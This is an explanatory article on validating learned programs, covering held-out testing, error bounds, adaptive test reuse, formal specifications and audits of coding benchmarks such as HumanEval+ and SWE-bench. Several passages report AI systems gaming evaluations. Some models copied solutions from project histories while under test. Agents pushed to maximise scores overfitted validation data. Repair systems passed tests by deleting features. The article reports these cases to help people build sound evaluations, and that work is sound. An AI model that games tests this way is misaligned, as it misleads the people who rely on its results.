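# Validating learned programs: held-out testing, distribution shift and formal verification

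## Learned programs and what it means for one to be correct

A learned program is a computer program produced from examples rather than written step by step. Its makers collect inputs together with the right outputs, and a training procedure or a search finds a program that reproduces those outputs. Speech recognisers, spam filters and the language models behind chatbots are made this way, as is some ordinary-looking code. Validating such a program means finding out whether it also gives right answers on inputs that nobody has tried yet. Most of the evidence comes from one of two methods. Held-out testing runs the program on examples not used to make it and counts the mistakes. Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that the program meets a precise statement of its task on every input within stated limits. The two methods were developed in different fields and support different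 conclusions about the same program.

The most familiar learned program is a trained neural network, a fixed arrangement of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs match the examples. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer (the kind of network inside today's language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. One entry adds them with 62 weights, all learned from data. The challenge has a separate category for networks whose weights the entrant worked out by analysis. Those networks have the same kinds of parts and run the same way, but they are not learned programs because their weights did not come from training.

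A learned program can also be readable code whose rules no person chose. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to add two strings of bits, then used an automated system to turn the network into a ten-step Python loop.

A program written in conventional code also counts as learned if it was selected for its behaviour on examples. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a system called TiCoder that selects programs this way. A language model proposes several candidate programs and possible tests, a user approves or rejects each test, and TiCoder discards any candidate that fails an approved test.

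A programmer who writes to a specification starts from a statement of what the program must do, picks a method that meets it, and can give a reason for each line. If an output is wrong, someone can usually trace the mistake to a place in the code. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) explain that bugs in a learned system can be in the data, the training code or the underlying software library. They also note that developers of ordinary software usually fix the expected outputs in advance, while the makers of a learned program often pay people to label examples by hand.

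### Four things that can come apart

DeepMind (2019) wrote that, to a programmer, a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. This definition works only if a specification exists and captures what people wanted, and neither is safe to assume for learned programs. The designer's intent, the written specification, the examples and what the finished program computes are four separate things.

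Lahiri uses the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers to show how the wording of a request can differ from what the user wants. Under one reading, the program should keep one copy of each number, so the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Under another, it should remove every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. A typical language model writes code for the first reading. If the user meant the second, the code is wrong for that user even though it implements the first reading perfectly.

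Formal language removes that kind of ambiguity, but a formal specification can still fail to capture what the user wants. GPT-4 wrote one in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required that everything in the result occur in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns the empty list meets both requirements, so a proof checker would not reject it. The specification should also have required everything the lists share to appear in the result. Automated tests of the specification revealed the omission. Lahiri argues more broadly that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right.

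According to MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, DeepMind's researchers similarly distinguish three specifications: the ideal specification, which is what the creators have in mind; the design specification, which is the objective that training optimises; and the revealed specification, which is how the system actually performs. The examples a program learns from need a separate category because they can be faulty, with noisy or biased labels, or unrepresentative of future inputs. Zhang and colleagues list both among the defects that testers look for in data. Even flawless examples don't fully specify a program, because many different programs fit the same finite list of examples. For instance, a program that finds the elements shared by two lists will return 2, 3 for the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 whether it keeps repeats or drops them. A further example, such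 as 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, is needed to distinguish the two programs. In a small study with 15 professional developers, asking users to rule on examples of this kind raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

A program's target function is the input-output rule it should compute. For some tasks, people can state the right answer for every possible input. For example, Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, train networks on examples of family relations such as "has a father", while a separate checker has the exact formula. But nobody has a formula for whether a photograph contains a cat, so labelled examples have to stand in for the target function.

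### Data splits, error rates and two senses of "correct"

Practitioners divide their examples into three groups. They use training data to set the weights, and validation data to make choices around training, such as how large to make the network or which of several trained networks to keep. They use held-out data, which most writers call test data, only to check the finished program. The European Union's AI Act defines these kinds of data similarly. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, testing data are for "an independent evaluation", whereas a validation set may be part of the training set.

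The labels "validation" and "test" are easy to misapply. Michaud and colleagues trained networks of a given size from five random starts, scored each on a batch of 65,536 "test" inputs, and tried larger sizes until one network scored 100%. They then searched back for the smallest size that worked. Because they used the scores to decide which network to keep, the batch served as validation data. This did little harm because they were studying whether code could be extracted from networks that already worked, but the 100% is not an independent test result. Similarly, a test used to choose one program from several candidates is not a held-out test of that program.

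A program's error rate on a set of inputs is the share it gets wrong, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. Papailiopoulos sets the pass mark at 99% accuracy on 10,000 held-out random pairs of numbers. One network with 95 weights passed with 99.03%, getting about 97 sums wrong.

Such a figure depends on which inputs occur and how often. An input distribution gives the probability of each input. The test distribution describes the inputs used in a test, and the deployment distribution describes those that arrive when the program is in use. For example, random ten-digit numbers have a very different distribution from the sums in a shop's accounts, which include many small amounts and round figures.

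Zhang and colleagues build their definition of correctness on this idea. Write *h*(*x*) for the program's answer to an input *x*, *c*(*x*) for the right answer, and *D* for the distribution of future inputs. The correctness of the program is then

*E*(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Testers can't see future inputs, so they draw *m* inputs from *D* as best they can and estimate the program's correctness as the share it answers correctly. Under this definition, correctness is a matter of degree and depends on *D*.

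An older tradition in computing sets a stricter standard, under which a program must be correct on every possible input. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but its users require all of them to be right because they do not know beforehand which ones they will need. Strictness also matters because large programs have many parts. Dijkstra estimated that if a program has *N* parts, each with probability *p* of being correct, the whole is correct with a probability of something like *p* to the power *N*. With a hundred parts at 99% each, that is about 37%.

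In the strict sense used here, a program is correct if it agrees with its target function on every input it should handle. Its accuracy is the fraction of inputs on which it agrees. A single such input with a wrong answer, called a counterexample, is enough to show that a program is not correct, however high its accuracy.

### A correct adder and a faulty one

The addition of whole numbers makes a convenient example, since nobody disputes the target function. Take two ten-bit numbers, meaning numbers from 0 to 1,023 in binary notation, with ten digits that are each 0 or 1. The ripple-carry method adds them as children add decimal numbers at school, from right to left, one position at a time. At each position there are three bits to combine: one from each number, and the carry from the position before. Two rules do all the work:

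- The sum bit is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.
- The new carry is 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

The carry starts at 0, and the carry out of the tenth position becomes the eleventh digit of the answer. (The loop that Michaud and colleagues extracted follows the same two rules but drops the eleventh digit.) Here is the method applied to 619 + 197, or 1001101011 + 0011000101 in binary, with position 1 as the rightmost digit.

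| Position | Bit of 619 | Bit of 197 | Carry in | Sum bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sum bits, read from the bottom row up, are 1100110000, which is 816. A position with two 1s produces a carry, a position with exactly one 1 passes an incoming carry along, and a position with two 0s stops it. In the table, the carry produced in position 1 passes through positions 2, 3 and 4 and stops at position 5.

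An adder is correct if it follows the two rules on every input. The faulty adder gives the same answers as the correct one except when a carry that starts in position 1 passes through all nine other positions. The right answer is then always 1,024, which is a 1 followed by ten 0s in binary, but the faulty adder returns 512. The sum 341 + 683 triggers this error. In binary, the numbers are 0101010101 and 1010101011. Both end in 1, and in every other position exactly one of them has a 1, so the carry passes through them all.

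The fault occurs when both bits in position 1 are 1 and each of the nine other positions holds a single 1. In each of those nine positions, the 1 may belong to either number, so 2⁹ = 512 pairs out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trigger the fault. They are the pairs of odd numbers that add up to 1,024. Although the faulty adder is not correct, it is about 99.95% accurate if every pair is equally likely, which is well above the pass mark in Papailiopoulos's challenge.

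Faults of roughly this kind arise in practice. MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a script for training a small transformer to add, tests the network on held-out sums grouped by their longest chain of carries. The network learns to handle single carries first, then progressively longer chains, up to the longest in its training range. Stopping training too early would leave an adder that handles short chains and fails on long ones. The faulty adder fails in a similar way, but only on one exact pattern.

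Anyone who could read the two programs would spot the exception. Even without reading them, a tester could quickly run both on all 1,048,576 pairs, but this soon becomes impractical as the inputs grow. Dijkstra's multiplier accepts 2⁵⁴ pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. For ten-digit decimal numbers there are 10²⁰ pairs, which would take about three million years at a million sums a second. Dijkstra warned that a tester who can only sample may miss whole classes of critical inputs, and he saw no hope of a convincing demonstration of correctness without looking at the structure inside the mechanism. Inside a trained network is a long list of weights. Suppose the two small adders stand in for programs that have far too many inputs to try and code that nobody can read. What evidence could a tester use to tell them apart?

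## What a test on withheld inputs can show

The easiest way to evaluate a learned program is to score it on its training examples, but a high score doesn't show that it will work on other inputs. Suppose a program stores the sums of 1,000 of the 1,048,576 possible pairs of numbers in a table and returns 0 for every other pair. It scores 100% on its training examples, as a correct adder would, but is right on only about 0.1% of all pairs because it has no rule for adding. Testing it on a few pairs outside the table would reveal the problem.

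Training scores also tend to be too high for programs that have learned something. Suppose 1,000 programs each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. There is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, but that program will get only five of the next ten right on average. Training searches a far larger set of candidates and keeps what fits the examples, including patterns that appear in them only by chance.

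If training picks the program with the highest score on the examples, that score is on average at least as high as the program's true accuracy, and usually higher. This is because the chosen program scores at least as well on the examples as the most accurate program in the set. The most accurate program is the same whichever examples are drawn, so its average score equals its true accuracy, which is at least as high as the chosen program's true accuracy.

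Withholding some inputs removes this bias. As Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, if a program is independent of the held-out data, its score on that data is a valid estimate of its true accuracy. How close the estimate is depends on the number of tests.

### Passing every test

A program with error rate *e* answers a random input correctly with probability 1 − *e*. If the tester draws *k* inputs independently, the probabilities multiply:

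Pr[no errors in *k* tests] = (1 − *e*)^*k*.

The faulty adder fails on 512 of 1,048,576 pairs, so *e* = 1/2048. It passes 1,000 random tests with probability (2047/2048)^1000, or about 61%. A tester needs 6,134 random tests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

In practice the tester doesn't know *e* and sees only that the program made no errors. The formula then works in reverse. Setting (1 − *e*)^*k* equal to 0.05 gives

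*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) ≈ 3/*k*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any program with a higher error rate than this had less than a 5% chance of passing, which makes 3/*k* a 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 65,536 tests without an error, the bound is about 0.0046%, or one error in 22,000 inputs.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) uses the exact version of this bound. Its system uses language models to translate written descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs, and to revise each result until a checker finds no errors. All 604 cases eventually passed the checker, which puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. The bound applies only to cases like those in the experiment, and a design can pass the checker without matching its description.

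The 95% describes the test, not the probability that this particular program is good, which also depends on how plausible a good program was before the test. Random tests can also miss a rarer fault. The faulty adder would have about one chance in 80 trillion of passing 65,536 random tests, but an adder that failed only on 341 + 683 would pass them 94% of the time. With ten-digit decimal numbers, an error rate of 0.0046% still means wrong answers for more than four quadrillion pairs.

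### Tests with some errors

Most learned programs get some answers wrong, and the tester then needs a margin around the observed error rate. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions, take it as their starting point. For a single program chosen before the test, it states that

Pr[observed and true error rates differ by more than *ε*] ≤ 2 exp(−2*ε*²*k*).

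Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives *ε* = √(ln 40 / 2*k*). With 10,000 tests, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true error rate is, but it gives a wider range than necessary when errors are rare. The 95-weight network in Papailiopoulos's challenge scored 99.03% on 10,000 sums. The inequality puts its true accuracy above 97.7%, while an exact calculation narrows the range to between 98.8% and 99.2%. This range still extends below the 99% pass mark, so the network may have passed partly by luck.

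### What selection costs

These bounds change if the tester uses the same test to choose among several programs. If 1,000 candidates each have an error rate of 1%, each has about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests, so about 49 of them will pass. The tester can pick one with a perfect score and wrongly conclude that its error rate is below 1%.

Adding up the candidates' chances of passing by luck corrects for this. If *N* candidates all have error rates above *e*, the probability that at least one passes all *k* tests is at most *N*(1 − *e*)^*k*. Setting this to 0.05 gives an error bound of about ln(20*N*)/*k*, which is 9.9/*k* for 1,000 candidates and 3/*k* for a single program. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 tests, the same correction widens the margin given by Hoeffding's inequality from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

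The bound rises slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on that number's logarithm. Choosing from a million programs raises it only to 16.8/*k*. The addition network that Michaud and colleagues selected on 65,536 inputs could therefore still have a useful bound. If they had chosen it from 50 networks, for instance, the bound would be about 0.01% instead of 0.0046%.

### Reusing a test after seeing the results

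The correction for selection works only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test data. Developers often look at a score, change the program and test again on the same data, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. The new program then depends on the test data through the earlier score.

Dwork and colleagues showed how far reusing held-out data can mislead. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss. The attributes carried no information about the labels, so no program could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the labels in the training data and showed a similar correlation in the held-out data. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into one classifier, a program that assigns labels, and tested it on the same held-out data.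 It scored over 63%, but was right only half the time on fresh data. For a program fixed in advance, Hoeffding's margin would have been 1.4 points. The score was inflated because each selected attribute had a tiny accidental correlation with the held-out labels, and the classifier combined 500 of these correlations.

Restricting how much the developer learns from each test can limit the damage. If the developer receives *b* yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^*b* possible sequences of answers, and so at most 2^*b* programs that could result. The correction for selection applies to all of them, including those the developer never wrote. Each answer adds about 0.7/*k* to the bound for a program that makes no errors, so ten answers raise it about as much as choosing among 1,000 candidates. A score reported to four decimal places can carry as much information as 13 yes-or-no answers.

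Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, sits between the developer and the held-out data. It compares each program's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that they roughly agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it stops answering after doing this a fixed number of times. It also adds noise to the comparison, so that no single held-out example has much influence on the answers. The number of programs it can score grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them have training and held-out scores that are far apart.

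In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes did carry some information, the analyst could still find a good classifier. Both runs used looser settings than the mathematical guarantee requires, so the guarantee does not cover them, but they are evidence that the method works in practice.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions where teams repeatedly submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Their paper describes a simple attack on ordinary leaderboards. A team submits many random sets of yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score better than chance, and then submits their majority answer to each question. The team's leaderboard score improves, while its accuracy on other data stays at 50%.

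The Ladder announces a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A team can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so the announcements reveal little about the test data. Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 therefore makes that error about ten times as large, while the Ladder's worst-case error bound rises by only about a quarter.

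Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition on the website Kaggle, and the Ladder produced almost the same rankings as the original leaderboard. Those teams had overfitted very little, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack. One team with many accounts can weaken the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a required amount of test data that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

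AI agents that write and test programs by themselves have made test-set reuse a more pressing problem. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave such agents a version of the Ladder that reported only whether each program beat the best so far. With 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, Hoeffding's margin grows from 2.4 points for the first program to 4.7 for the seventh improvement. On all eight tasks, agents with this minimal feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

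Agents that saw full scores didn't overfit noticeably either, which fits with findings on heavily reused public benchmarks. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, studied a system that proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds and tested them all on the same 2,000 examples. When the system accepted the best-scoring change each round, 75 of about 390 accepted changes brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. With the team's method, REUSE, the system learns only which change was accepted, if any, and a change needs stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. REUSE accepted no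 false improvements in 30 runs, and the overall gain was almost the same, 7.02 points against 7.04. A simpler correction, which allows for all 1,600 possible comparisons but not for adaptive reuse, also avoided false improvements, but it was so strict that it let fewer real improvements through and the gain fell to 2.35 points.

The most direct remedy is to keep a final test out of the development process. The rules for AI agents in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keep the test data off the machine where the agents work and allow only the operator to run the final evaluation. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which uses agents to improve the software around a language model, freezes each candidate before the held-out test. It rejects any candidate that fails and never uses the result to guide another attempt.

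### What the bounds take for granted

The simple bounds assume that the program was fixed before the test, that the tester drew the inputs independently, that inputs in use will come from the same distribution, and that the answer key is correct. Withholding the test data until the program is final satisfies the first assumption.

Tests are not independent when they resemble one another. A thousand sums made by slightly changing ten originals may provide little more evidence than the original ten. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

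An unreliable answer key can mislead a tester more than a small sample can. If the tester used the faulty adder to produce the key, the faulty adder would score 100% and the correct one would appear to make mistakes. For addition, producing the key with an independent calculator avoids this problem. When people label the examples by hand, collecting more labels doesn't remove an error that the labellers share.

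The assumption that fails most easily is that the inputs in use will follow the test distribution. A tester can withhold data, draw inputs at random and check labels, but users decide which inputs the program receives later. Existing test cases often don't follow the distribution in use even at the start, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that the same operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. If an office used the faulty adder only to check that two parts of a budget add up to 1,024 units, about half its sums could be wrong.

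### When failures must be extremely rare

Even if every assumption holds, testing becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/*k* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous running.

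Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If one copy is tested, the expected wait for a failure is about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it is still 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

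Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix bugs as they appear, measure how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one program in their data, the extrapolated rate reached the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring the rate of joint failures directly would require the testing that the method was meant to avoid.

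Testing is more practical for a program that runs rarely and can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. This doesn't help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

Engineers know something about a program before they test it, such as who wrote it, how its developers worked and how similar programs have performed. An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, then updates those probabilities using the results.

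Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much this helps. For an assessor who starts with essentially no knowledge, and for a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure,

Pr[no failure in the next *t* hours] = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. Stronger prior beliefs in its reliability improve the result, but the result then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially believe that before testing begins.

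A good track record rarely justifies such a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all ten previous uses, the same kind of calculation gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that it will succeed again. Combining a good record with a clean test helps, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that this wouldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

They returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the answer key limited the confidence those tests could give. They said their argument did not set one numerical limit for all software. They also gave more weight to evidence about a program's "probability of perfection", the probability that it contains no faults at all. If an assessor has good grounds for being 90% sure that a program is perfect,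 it has at least a 90% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, however short the test, but such grounds are hard to find.

Other statisticians have tried to make the choice of prior beliefs less arbitrary. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako (2025) considers a collection of prior beliefs and calculates the lowest resulting probability of future failure-free operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies prior beliefs under which a similarly cautious assessor's confidence eventually falls rather than rises as failure-free runs accumulate. When runs are strongly correlated, a long series of successes is weak evidence because even a mediocre program may produce one.

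Regulators and engineers can also avoid relying on a single program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who need a lower overall risk must add separate safety mechanisms.

Where the code is available, proof can reduce the amount of sampling needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a tool called DiSE that divides a program's inputs into regions according to the branches in its code. In the paper's example, an automated solver immediately proves that a safety monitor returns "safe" for every input below 50, and these make up 99.43% of the inputs it receives. The possible fault lies among the rest, which random testing would reach only once in about 176 tries. DiSE samples only that region and combines the results with the proof. On programs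 whose rare failures were concentrated in this way, it needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. It still requires a known input distribution and code whose branches it can follow.

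## What happened when test suites were extended or replaced

Running a program on a second test of the same task can show how much passing the first test means. A correct program should pass both. If a program passes the first but fails the second, the first test may have had too few inputs, its answers may have leaked to the program's author, or developers may have reused it until their programs fitted its incidental features. The second test can also be wrong. Most audits of this kind are of code written by language models.

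### More tests for short functions

HumanEval is a public set of 164 small Python tasks, each with a description, a reference solution and an average of 9.6 tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised that average to 764.1. ChatGPT wrote about 30 inputs per task, and a mutation program then produced about 1,000 more by making small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. The team took a reference solution's output as the correct answer for each input. They called the extended set HumanEval+ and ran it on code from 26 language models.

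Nearly every score fell. With one program per task, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of its 145 passing programs were wrong. The largest relative fall for any model on this measure was 23.1%. In one task, ChatGPT had to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. Its program passed all the original tests even though it sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order.

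HumanEval had too few tests, but the choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ down to 16.1 tests per task, and GPT-4 still scored 78.0%. When they chose tests only to cover the same branches of the reference code as the full set, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its score on the original HumanEval. Choosing tests that had exposed errors in other models' programs worked much better, evidently because different models make some of the same mistakes. With 13.8 of those tests per task, GPT-4 scored 78.7%.

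Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs and three were too slow. A function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed this.

### Repairs to real software

SWE-bench uses larger tasks, taken from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a patch (a set of code changes) that solves it. The tests come from the developers' fix, and the agent doesn't see them. Some check that the problem is fixed, and others check that existing features still work. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 of them, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 that OpenAI selected after professional developers reviewed the descriptions and tests.

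In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 patches that GPT-4 had written through a system called SWE-Agent and that had passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the developers' fix. For 82 patches (32.67%), the problem description or its comments already contained the solution. Another 78 (31.08%) had passed because the tests were weak. Of these, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete and nine changed different files or functions from the developers' fix. The remaining 91 patches looked correct.

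Those 91 are 3.97% of the full benchmark (one passage of the paper gives 5.49%), compared with an official score of 12.47%. The comparison overstates how many patches were wrong. A patch copied from the problem description may still work, and the official score included 35 patches that the team left out because the logs did not confirm that they had passed.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) automated part of this work. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and the team ran both the developers' fixes and the agents' patches against them. When a patch behaved differently from the fix, two researchers judged whether the original tests had been inadequate. In SWE-bench Verified they found 26 tasks with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 agent patches that had passed those tests (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite they found 23 such tasks, and 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong. One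 task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. The original test removed values from both variables at once, so an agent's patch passed even though it stopped with an error when only one variable had gaps.

These percentages apply only to tasks where UTBoost found a weakness, so they are not error rates for all passing patches. Yu and colleagues also found that the software that read the test logs had missed some failures because it misread output that ran over two lines. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite, some of which the new tests had also caught. Altogether, 345 patches had wrongly counted as passes. The effect on scores was modest. The top system on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and no listed system on Lite lost as much as three points.

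A later audit by some of the same researchers found far more errors. For *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for code that the original tests never ran. GPT-5 also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to catch them. The team ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the existing tests, all from the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.78%), whereas UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same set. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, 25 patches sent a database password to another program without first converting it to text. The original test used only text passwords, so it could not catch the error.

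Stronger tests can also reject correct code. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. The team corrected these tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683.

SWE-bench's original tests have the same defect. One task asks for a date widget that doesn't crash when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0", which the description never mentions. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), Aggarwal and Hu had two language models judge whether tests required behavior missing from the task descriptions. On tasks with known answers, the models flagged 89% of the overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When another step loosened the flagged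 tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed, which would raise some systems' scores by up to 12 points. Some of those patches are probably wrong, since forcing the same step to loosen unflagged tests made 29% of failing patches pass.

Weak tests may therefore inflate a leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified, while overly strict tests may lower it. The corrections for these two problems don't simply cancel, because a patch that passes a loosened test might still fail a stronger one.

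### Leaked answers

A correct patch still works if a language model copied it from memory. But the model is also a learned program, and people use its benchmark score to predict how it will do on problems whose answers it hasn't seen. Leaked answers make that prediction too optimistic.

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because of growing contamination, meaning that tasks and solutions had entered the models' training data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could reproduce some of the developers' fixes from memory.

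Testing a model on newer tasks avoids this kind of leak, but newer tasks may also be harder. Aleithan and colleagues collected problems newer than the models' training data. SWE-Agent with GPT-4 solved 0.55% of them, and AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o solved 3.83%, against 18.83% on the original leaderboard. The best agent in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) solved 19.25% of a set of new tasks. It solved 22.96% of those from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. This suggests that agents had an advantage on familiar projects.

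In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of memory and difficulty more carefully. They kept the tasks of SWE-bench Verified but reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the parts near the fault without changing what the code did. Pass rates for four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. Because unfamiliar names could make any task harder, they also made the same changes to tasks created after the models' release. The agents had to work harder on these tasks, but their pass rate held, so lost familiarity better explains the fall on the old tasks.

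OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then audited the benchmark. An automated check flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human reviewers flagged 34.1%. Overly strict tests were among the main causes. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models, while being tested, copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

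### Tests that the programmer can see

Hidden tests are most informative when a program was written to pass a different, visible set. Researchers in automated program repair encountered overfitting to visible tests before language models could write useful code. Their systems tried many small changes to a faulty program until it passed its tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, judged repairs to students' faulty programs on a separate set of tests. Many repairs passed the tests that guided the search but failed others. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for three repair systems and found that most were incorrect and amounted to deleting a feature. Deleting a feature is an easy way to stop it from causing failures if no test checks that it works.

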